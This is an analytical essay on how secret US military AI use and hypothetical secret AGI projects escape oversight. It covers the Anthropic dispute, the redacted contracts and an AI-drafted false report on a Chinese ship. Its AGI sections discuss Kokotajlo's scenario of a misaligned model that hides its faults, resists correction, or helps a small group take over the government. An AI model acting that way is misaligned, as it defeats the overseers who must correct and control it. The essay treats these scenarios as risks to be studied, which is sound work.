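In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform that gave military staff access to Google's Gemini. Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'* describes a screenshot, posted on Reddit almost at once, in which the chatbot judged that an order to kill two survivors of a missile strike was illegal. A military source who asked it a similar question got much the same answer. Within five months, by the Pentagon's count, 1.3 million of its employees had used its AI tools. Nobody could hide a chatbot with that many users, even though Groves could keep the workers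 at Oak Ridge from knowing what they were making.

In January 2026 Hegseth published a memorandum telling his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (quoted in Goussac and Boulanin, 2026, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*). He promised staff the leading American models "at all classification levels". He also told officials to include a right to "any lawful use" in AI contracts, which soon led to a dispute with Anthropic.

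### Use in Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. The public learned only in mid-February, from unnamed sources, that the forces had used Claude. Later that month, xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems (Axios, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

The United States went to war with Iran at the end of February, and by March journalists were reporting that the military used AI models to analyse targets there. Hegseth said American forces were using "every tool of AI" in the war, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. His statement confirms very little about how the models were used. Analysing targets could mean translating an intercepted message or ranking buildings to bomb, where a mistake is far more dangerous.

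A separate investigation in The New Republic suggests, based on contracting records and commanders' statements, that the AI used in Iran is spreading to nuclear planning, including "left of launch" operations. These aim to disable an enemy's missiles before launch, as the United States allegedly tried to do in North Korea. Contracting records are better evidence of what the military wants to buy than of what it has used.

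### Training on secrets

A model on a classified network can read a secret document to answer a question without permanently learning anything from it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises a March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train a copy of a company's model on classified material, such as surveillance reports, in a secure data centre. Training adjusts the numbers that determine a model's answers, so the copy would retain some of what it had read. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials planned to start with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. These details come from one unnamed defence official describing a plan, so they do not establish that anyone has yet trained a model on classified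 data.

Training on secret data would give the military more to hide. Researchers showed in 2021 that language models can repeat passages of their training data word for word, so a model trained on secret reports would have to be kept secret too. Such training would also conflict with compartmentation, because a user cleared for only one of two secret programmes might extract facts about the other from a model trained on both. The Pentagon could train a separate copy for each group of users, but each copy would be trained on less information and testers would have more models to check. Outsiders could still study the company's public version, but it might behave quite differently from the military one.

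### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The designation obliged military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

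Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The case also made internal Pentagon reasoning public. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who wrote it after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Michael had assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them, a claim the government later abandoned. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology just days before the designation. Officials also kept discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin thought none of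 this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude. Michael said in the summer that the department was about two-thirds of the way to replacing Anthropic's technology, partly with OpenAI and Google models on classified networks (the figure is from MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation*). The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reports that the judges in Anthropic's second case, in a federal appeals court in Washington, sounded sceptical of the company in May and had not ruled by the end of August.

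The lawsuit revealed much about how the government treated a supplier, but Lin did not have to decide what Claude had been used for in Venezuela or Iran, or whether that use was lawful.

### The contract records

The American news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. It published the results on 8 September in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), almost 14 months after the Pentagon announced the contracts. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting" and to exchange information with the military. According to contract language quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, they would also forecast the risks of their own future models so that the Pentagon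 could "avoid strategic surprise".

Its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls this a conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell its next model does have a reason to play down the dangers. But the companies see new models before anyone else, so their forecasts would be useful if independent testers checked them.

One released document described OpenAI models for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely refuse a request. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help choose people to bomb. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the document was an early draft. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the outlet had requested only final contracts and that no page was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the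 document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours and said days later that the document was not final.

This shows that the Pentagon wanted such models, as OpenAI concedes in its own account, but not that OpenAI agreed to build them. The contract of 27 February, which allowed OpenAI's models onto classified networks, has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of that section's text.

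Other requests have produced even less. 404 Media asked about a generative AI test for which the Air Force Research Laboratory had paid a company more than $100,000. The title of its article, *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*, suggests that it received whole pages of redactions.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report from that spring, during the war with Iran. The report warned the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

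An analyst in a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* cites four CNN sources who described preparations to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Officials then checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot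 the analyst had used. The Pentagon and the command concerned did not respond to its questions.

Four sources provide fairly good evidence that a false report written with AI set off preparations to intercept a Chinese ship, but weak evidence that war was close, because nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, suggests that the episode could have led to human extinction. His article is commentary on CNN's reporting and adds no new evidence about the ship.

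People made every decision in this episode, so a promise to keep humans in control would probably not have prevented it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a promise in November 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The danger in this case came from an ordinary-looking document that officers had learned to trust. One of CNN's sources said such errors were not isolated, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian-language report *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, but no one has said how many there have been.

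### How long each step stayed secret

| Step | When it happened | When and how the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude offered on a secret-level network | November 2024 | At once, from the companies |
| Contracts with four AI companies | July 2025 | Same day, from the Pentagon; redacted text in September 2026, through a lawsuit |
| GenAI.mil | December 2025 | Same day, from Hegseth |
| "AI-first" memorandum | January 2026 | Within days, from the Pentagon |
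| Claude used in the capture of Maduro | 3 January 2026 | About six weeks later, from unnamed sources |
| AI used to analyse targets in Iran | From about the end of February 2026 | By March, from press reports; details still secret |
| Orders against Anthropic | 27 February 2026 | Same day; internal reasoning later, in court |
| OpenAI contract for classified networks | 27 February 2026 | Next day, from OpenAI; redacted text in September |
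| Plan to train models on classified data | Start unknown | March 2026, from an unnamed official |
| Classified-network agreements with eight companies | Announced 1 May 2026 | Same day, from the Pentagon; terms still unpublished in July |
| False report about a Chinese ship | Spring 2026 | Roughly three to six months later, from CNN's sources |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Same day, from Trump |

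The government generally disclosed purchases and policies itself. The public has learned about the use of AI in operations through leaks, and about the terms of the contracts mostly through a lawsuit. The table omits anything still secret, so it makes the delays look shorter than they are.

This pattern arises because AI companies advertise their new models to customers and investors, publish test results and let millions of people try them. A government that buys such a model therefore has little chance of hiding the model's existence, and a rival can learn much of what the model can do by opening an account. The government can still hide how it has changed the model and what it uses the modified version for. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the Army controlled every stage and could hide the whole project from anyone who had no spies.

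The seller's publicity can also mislead a rival. A foreign analyst who tested the public version of ChatGPT would conclude that it refuses to pick targets, but a military version might not refuse.

### What outsiders know about China

China's leaders are open about their aims, though their statements don't show how much progress they have made. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up work on "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

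In June 2024 a paper by a group that included researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool based on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Reuters reported on the paper that November. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could not prevent it because it had put the model online for anyone to download. In early 2025 a Chinese military hospital said it was using a DeepSeek model to suggest treatments to doctors.

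In October 2025 Reuters reported finding about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that named DeepSeek. An American official had earlier cited more than 150 mentions in purchasing records, but his figure included organisations tied to the defence industry, and Reuters could not verify it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies and universities outside the traditional state arms industry.

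A tender is good evidence that a unit wanted something on a certain date, but it does not show whether the supplier delivered it, whether it worked or whether anyone used it in an operation. Secret purchases do not appear in public records. Suppliers may also mention DeepSeek because the name is fashionable.

Conversely, much of the important military use could be missing from the tenders. DeepSeek publishes the trained weights of its models, so a Chinese military unit can download one, run it on its own computers and adapt it without signing a contract or telling the company. Such use leaves even less evidence than the Pentagon's use of Claude.

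Little else is publicly known. No reliable public account describes the Chinese armed forces using a frontier model in combat. China has no independent press to report such use, and its courts would not make the army hand over contracts. Its main academic database restricted foreign access to some collections in 2023, and a revised secrecy law in 2024 widened the range of information that officials must protect. No Chinese counterpart to the false report about the ship has become public, but this offers little reassurance because a similar mistake in Beijing would probably stay secret for much longer.

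### Who can check the Pentagon

Goussac and Boulanin interviewed officials who buy military technology and still found it "difficult to establish" how governments apply their own commitments on responsible AI. Outsiders in the United States depend largely on a few institutions with better access.

Congress pays for the systems and could in principle demand to see anything. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details about how it planned to use AI or what safeguards it had. She asked for the full terms of the eight agreements announced in May. She also asked whether the military used AI at any stage of selecting targets. Journalists had reported that it did so in a war that was by then more than four months old.

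Warren opposes the administration and wrote her letter for the public. It does not rule out secret briefings for committee leaders, like those Stimson gave in 1944. Still, it is striking that a member of the responsible committee had to ask for the contracts.

A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports is not a weapon, so the law would not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about the false report on the ship.

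The Pentagon's inspector general has investigators with security clearances and can publish unclassified findings. The secretary of defence can stop an inquiry that involves intelligence or operational plans, but the inspector must then tell Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen counterparts in other departments. That year the Pentagon halved the office that independently tests its weapons, a cut that Khlaaf criticises in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

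Even a well-staffed inspector would struggle with the number of prompts. The Pentagon counted "tens of millions" from its employees in five months. If there were 30 million and one in 100,000 led to a dangerous error, there would be 300 such errors. An inspector who read 1,000 prompts at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. Inspectors would do better if staff had to report mistakes and disclose the use of AI in every intelligence report.

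Courts can act only when somebody brings a case. Anthropic could sue because the government had punished it openly, and The Intercept could sue because the law gives anyone a right to request records. Someone the military has watched or attacked with the help of AI is in a much weaker position. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that people who suspected secret surveillance could not sue because they could not show that it had affected them. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

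The companies know more about the models than any of these institutions do, but not necessarily more about how they are used. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into the models it had delivered for national security systems. This cleared the company of planning sabotage, but it also means Anthropic would have struggled to find out whether the military was respecting its two limits. OpenAI says it secured limits on autonomous killing and domestic spying, but The Intercept interprets its contract as ultimately allowing any use the government considers legal. If that is right, the government decides what the limits mean and is usually the only party that can see whether it follows them.

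### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, describes the general problem in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). Large AI models are black boxes, meaning that engineers can see what goes in and comes out but not how the model reaches its answer. A government that uses one for national security places it inside a second black box of classification and closed decision-making.

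Democracies have long relied on substitutes for the public to oversee secret national security decisions, such as congressional committees, inspectors general, courts and government lawyers. They can ask an official to explain a decision. Deeks argues that AI weakens this oversight because the official may not know why the system recommended a target or flagged a suspect. The overseers then cannot easily judge whether the decision was lawful or competent, even with full security clearance.

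She proposes that Congress pass a law for the riskiest uses, modelled partly on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and inform the intelligence committees. She also looks to less traditional checks, including allied governments and technology companies.

The false report about the ship supports the half of her argument that concerns secrecy. Secrecy kept the episode from the public for months, and the standard format hid the chatbot's part in it from readers inside the military. But officials did not need to understand how the chatbot worked to find the mistake. They went back to the original intelligence and saw that it did not support the conclusion. When people can check an AI system's claim against evidence, understanding how the system works may matter less than having time to check. It matters more when a system ranks thousands of targets,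 because people cannot recheck them all without giving up the speed they wanted from it.

Deeks's plan also depends on Congress wanting the information. Members who support a president often prefer not to embarrass him, and a notification law would inform only a few members.

### The case for classification

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew which signals an American model relied on to find missile launchers could fake those signals or avoid producing them. In Green and Long's terms, such a model is a clandestine capability, and the enemy might need only new procedures to counter it. Details of an analysis can also expose the spy or intercepted radio link that supplied the data. A model trained on classified reports would be worth stealing for what it had memorised.

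These reasons apply strongly to current operations, training data and known weaknesses, but much less to contract terms. The Pentagon openly insists on "any lawful use", and an enemy would gain little from reading the exact wording. It is also unclear how a foreign army could use the phrase "minimal refusal rates". The government released the section containing that phrase in one version of OpenAI's contract and redacted it in a later one. The section's contents may have changed, the redaction may protect a company's trade secrets, or officials may have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

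The Pentagon's argument against letting companies set limits is separate from the argument for secrecy, and it has some merit. Khlaaf, who distrusts the military's use of AI, also worries about private companies taking decisions in war that are ultimately the state's responsibility. Voters can't remove the head of Anthropic as they can a president. But that is a reason for Congress to set the limits, and Congress would need to know how the military uses the models to set them sensibly.

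Secrecy can also endanger the military itself, as it did at Oak Ridge. If a chatbot invents a cargo and analysts in another command never hear about it, they may repeat the mistake.

### A task force under the intelligence chief

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Force is not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out, so it is not itself a government project to build superintelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do.

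The Force's other leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) quotes the post in which Trump said that the Force would deal with consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, and report to him and his chief of staff.

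The Force is also expected to study how the government learns of hacks and other incidents involving AI. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he is well placed to collect their reports of chatbot errors. But he and Michael would be examining their own organisations' use of AI, and Trump's announcement does not require them to publish their findings.

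## A secret state project to build superintelligence

There is no publicly known secret state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Super Intelligence Force only coordinates policy. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with a comparison to the Manhattan Project, is public and aims to speed up scientific research. This does not prove that no secret project exists, because a well-hidden one would leave no public trace. For now, public writing about such a project consists of forecasts, proposals and arguments about whether the secrecy would be wise.

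### Forecasts and designs

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would take charge of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at essentially any intellectual task. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location between late 2026 and 2028, mainly to stop China from stealing their work. He also expected Congress to vote trillions of dollars for chips and power. Spending on that scale would be hard to hide, so the project would conceal its methods and progress more than its existence.

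Governments have rarely taken over technologies as general as AI. Armies depend on electricity, computers and the internet, but mostly buy them from private companies and keep only the military applications secret. The Pentagon has treated frontier models the same way so far. Aschenbrenner's forecast would be more plausible if a model were dangerous by itself, as a nuclear bomb is, and did not need secret data or equipment to be useful in war.

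In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It recommended long-term contracts and funding for AI and data centre companies, but did not say that the work should be secret.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. Technical staff would report to the project's leadership every quarter, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Separate teams would audit the safety work, estimate the risk of catastrophe,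 follow China's progress and develop ways to verify a future treaty.

A civilian board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, would vote on whether the project could proceed at set points, such as before it trained a model and before it used the model internally. The technical staff would need to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and win over more than a simple majority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Pausing would be hard to reconcile with the usual reason for starting such a project, which is to reach AGI before China.

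### The argument for secrecy

The argument for secrecy has four premises: that disclosing progress helps rivals catch up, that secrecy prevents this because rivals will not find out in other ways, that a small group with security clearances can judge the dangers, and that the public can give or refuse its consent later, through Congress, the courts and elections.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from AI Futures Project.

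### Does disclosure help rivals?

Kokotajlo once believed that announcing a breakthrough would make rivals race harder. He now thinks an announcement would change little, because rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway.

A commenter on an online forum objected that the argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* ignores other American companies. The commenter said these companies spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so they would learn more from disclosure than China would. Published results could show them which line of research works and help them raise money for it. Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already.

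Some disclosures would help rivals more than others. Test scores show what is possible, and training methods show how to achieve it. A rival with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, would not need to develop the model itself. Kokotajlo wants to publish the scores and protect the weights. Publishing the scores would still help rivals somewhat, as the bombing of Hiroshima helped other countries' physicists by showing that an atomic bomb would work.

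### Will rivals find out anyway?

Kokotajlo thinks a project could hide AGI from the American public for months, partly because AI systems would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it. But he expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, and notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

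RAND researchers judged that AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers, according to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by different experts (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Hastings-Woodhouse cites another RAND finding, that preventing theft by such hackers may be impossible without government help. Supporters of a state project can use this finding to argue for one.

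In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre. But they also ask whether AI will be able to work out secrets from information that nobody thought to protect, which would make secrecy harder for everyone.

Protecting a model's weights is probably easier than hiding that a project exists and is doing well. If a few hundred prominent researchers all moved to a secure site, people would notice, even if nobody could copy the researchers' work.

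If rivals are likely to learn something anyway, the government gains little by hiding it. Suppose that a model's test results would save a rival six months, but there is a 75 per cent chance that its spies would get them even if they were kept secret. Publishing the results would then save the rival only a month and a half on average. If the chance were 25 per cent, publishing would save it four and a half months.

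### Can a small group judge the dangers?

Kokotajlo expects a secret project to put only a few dozen people in charge of making its models safe and checking whether they are. An equally small group of company leaders and officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would have a strong incentive to believe that their project was safe.

Kokotajlo's main fear is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Tests might reveal such a fault, or the model might hide it and resist correction. If the model were more capable than its developers and had access to their most important systems, one hidden fault could cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would most likely lead to a misaligned superhuman model that the people in charge believe is aligned. He gives rough probabilities for different outcomes, but they are not much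 use because they add up to 95 per cent and include two categories he never defines.

The Manhattan Project's physicists, working in secret, correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and supporters of secrecy can cite this as a precedent. Those physicists could calculate the answer from known physical laws, but as Kokotajlo points out, nobody has comparable laws for predicting which goals a model will acquire in training. A small group is therefore more likely to be wrong about AI, and outside checks would be more valuable.

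He would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company still used internally. He estimates that his proposals together would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety work. That seems optimistic, since many of the newcomers would know little about the subject. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Researchers could also misuse a powerful model, although commenters on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought automatic monitoring and human checks on about one conversation in a thousand would limit this.

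The best reply for defenders of secrecy is probably that the small group can be improved. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a procedure for dissent based on one at the American nuclear regulator. A panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would hear each objection. The objector could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal. This would make it much harder for managers to ignore a worried engineer, but it would not help with a danger nobody inside the project had thought of.

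A government could also give more outside experts security clearances. Kokotajlo predicts that the White House would bring in only a few, because each one might leak information.

### Can consent come afterwards?

Supporters of a state project can point out that an elected president would control it. Aschenbrenner trusts the American system of checks and balances more than he trusts company executives. When the public learned of the atomic bomb, most people approved of using it.

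Consent after the fact is meaningful only if people can still refuse. Congress had the power to take control of the atomic project from the Army in 1945, and used it in 1946. Kokotajlo doubts that this would be possible with AI. A few people who commanded a loyal superintelligence could use it to take over the government. Or they might fear a trial for earlier reckless decisions and ask the model how to avoid one.

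He does not think the president's involvement would be much of a safeguard. The project's leaders would have good reason to brief the president early and ask for help in keeping the technology from China. If an employee later reported wrongdoing, the president would be inclined to see that employee as a traitor.

One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that openness would spread power more widely, because the government might seize a developer's model once the developer disclosed its work, and because there is no reliable way to combine everyone's wishes into instructions for the model. This is a good reason not to expect transparency to solve the problem. But Kokotajlo claims only that a takeover becomes less likely when more people know what is going on, which seems right.

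A more convincing answer is to ask for consent in advance. Congress could debate the project openly, set up Hastings-Woodhouse's board by law and let the project keep its technical details secret. This would mean giving up both keeping the project's existence secret and the claim that consent can wait. Her paper doesn't cover the general danger of concentrated power, although she wants the government to plan for an attempted coup by people inside the project.

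### The Apollo alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) want the United States to lead in AGI but would model the effort on the Apollo programme, which, unlike the Manhattan Project, was public and under civilian control. Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so he is unlikely to be hostile to military AI. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, equivalent to about $100 billion a year now.

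They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI, and that people do not adopt technology they distrust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with bombs. They also think an attempt to keep knowledge of AGI secret would fail, because AI methods have been spreading around the world since 2017. An openly military race might provoke China, and they doubt that America would win it, since China builds power stations much faster.

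Chessen and Martell's programme would pay for education, civilian uses of AI, safety research, new sources of energy and diplomacy with China. This answers the argument for secrecy only if AGI is mainly useful as a general technology that many people apply. They believe it is, and reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing. If they are wrong, Apollo is a less useful guide, because a thief could not have copied a Moon rocket and used it against its owner.

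Apollo was part of a race and had secret counterparts. While NASA broadcast its launches, the National Reconnaissance Office was operating spy satellites, and the US government did not acknowledge that office until 1992. A public AGI programme could also have a hidden military branch.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that falls behind might attack the leader. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and that a state that expected this would not make the bid. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI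 Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The threat of sabotage works only if each side can see much of what the other is doing. The rival must learn that the project exists and tell it apart from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. It must also judge how close the project is to success, because sabotage would be useless once the project had succeeded and would look like unprovoked aggression if it came years too early. The state running the project must believe that its rival can see all this, or it may hope to finish unnoticed. The rival must also be able to tell whether the state is holding back, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to show restraint.

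A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the other state is about to achieve dominance, *D* what the rival would lose if that happened, and *A* the cost of an attack that would certainly prevent it. The rival attacks if

*p* × *D* > *A*

If *D* is 1,000 and *A* is 100, the rival attacks whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. If the rival can't see what the other state is doing, *p* is just its general suspicion. If that suspicion is 5 per cent, the rival never attacks, and a real bid goes ahead. If it is 15 per cent, the rival attacks even if the other state has no such project. Restraint doesn't make an attack less likely in either case, so the threat of attack cannot deter the other state from making a bid.

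Now suppose the rival has spies who raise the alarm about 90 per cent of real bids for dominance but also about 10 per cent of harmless projects. If the rival initially sees a 5 per cent chance of a real bid, an alarm raises it to 32 per cent, and the rival attacks. Without an alarm the chance falls below 1 per cent, and the rival does nothing. A state that bids for dominance is then nine times as likely to be attacked as one with a harmless project, which could well deter such bids. But about two alarms in three would be false, and each could start a war over a harmless project.

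### When rivals cannot see

Karl Mueller of RAND points out in Kreps and colleagues' collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He adds that a state losing the AI race might accept retaliation against its own AI industry if it could cripple the leading state's. He compares this to giving up a rook to capture a queen.

According to Pruet and colleagues, a state that is behind in AI loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it has a strong reason to attack first if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. A government is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. Secrecy takes away that reassurance, because a rival that cannot tell which situation it is in may attack early, while it still knows where the data centres are.

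A rival might also respond by speeding up its own work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that states which cannot observe one another's AI will assume the worst, and that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an American project might take needless risks because its leaders wrongly believed they were in a race, as the Manhattan Project's leaders believed they were with Germany. American technology shares fell sharply when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from earlier trends. Governments would probably misjudge a hidden model by more, since anyone could download and test R1.

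Kreps proposes reducing the uncertainty by moving towards AGI quickly and with moderate openness. States could see one another's test results and computing power but not one another's code. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies that speed makes developers cut corners on safety. He seems right that speed is a danger in itself. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness, which a secret project would remove.

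### What critics and the authors say

Mueller doubts that MAIM would resemble nuclear deterrence. A few warheads can do enormous damage, whereas the American AI industry is large, partly duplicated and privately owned, so keeping it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult. Chinese leaders might also prefer spying to sabotage if they expected to copy American advances and apply them better.

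In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon questions whether AI could bring dominance. He argues that AGI would not allow a state to destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces in one strike or to block every missile fired in return. A nuclear power that lost the race could therefore still deter an invasion. If leaders accepted this, they would have much less reason for sabotage, but they might not accept it during a crisis.

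Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognised that a state's AI project may be hard for its rivals to see. They expected states to spy on one another, and argued that the threat of sabotage would also give a state leverage to demand inspections, so it would not have to rely on spies alone. A state can make this threat before it knows what a rival is computing, because a satellite can reveal a suspicious data centre and give the state grounds to demand more information. In a reply to critics in September 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best option available.

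The other state might not agree to inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (in Kreps et al.) write that inspectors could expose algorithms, training data and how armed forces use AI. A state might refuse them for that reason even if it was not seeking dominance, much as Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly to protect himself. Its rival would then have to guess whether it was seeking dominance, and the refusal would add to the rival's suspicion.

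A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centres, since an enemy must find them before it can attack them. Mueller lists concealment among the possible defences but warns that a government cannot maximise both protection and reassurance.

### Secrecy from rivals and secrecy from citizens

The case for hiding information from a foreign government differs from the case for hiding it from the public, and both depend on what the information is.

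| Information | What a rival could do with it | What citizens could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The project exists | Start its own project or plan sabotage | Object, vote and question the cost |
| How capable the models are | Estimate how much time it has | Prepare for the effects |
| Weights and training methods | Copy the models | Very little, except through independent researchers |
| Evidence about safety | Make its own models safer, or look for weaknesses to exploit | Judge a risk that they bear |
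| Who controls the models, and for what | Anticipate military plans | Notice an abuse of power |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for weights and training methods, which would help a rival a great deal and most citizens hardly at all, and hardest to justify for safety evidence and the rules on who may use the models. Kokotajlo argues that publishing a safety case would mostly tell China things that it already knew or that would not help it race. This is probably true of the safety case's main argument, but some details, such as a known way to make a model malfunction, would be worth keeping secret.

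The capability of the models is a harder case. A government that wants to surprise its rivals will hide it from everyone, because the models are then a clandestine capability in Green and Long's sense. A government that fears a preventive attack may want rivals to know that its models are less advanced than they suppose, and it would then lose little by also telling its own citizens. Pruet and colleagues consider it difficult to say when such disclosure is stabilising.

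A secret project is worst when foreign spies have penetrated it but citizens have never heard of it, because it gains little time over its rivals and nobody outside can question its decisions. The Manhattan Project came close to this, and Kokotajlo expects a secret AGI project to follow the same pattern.

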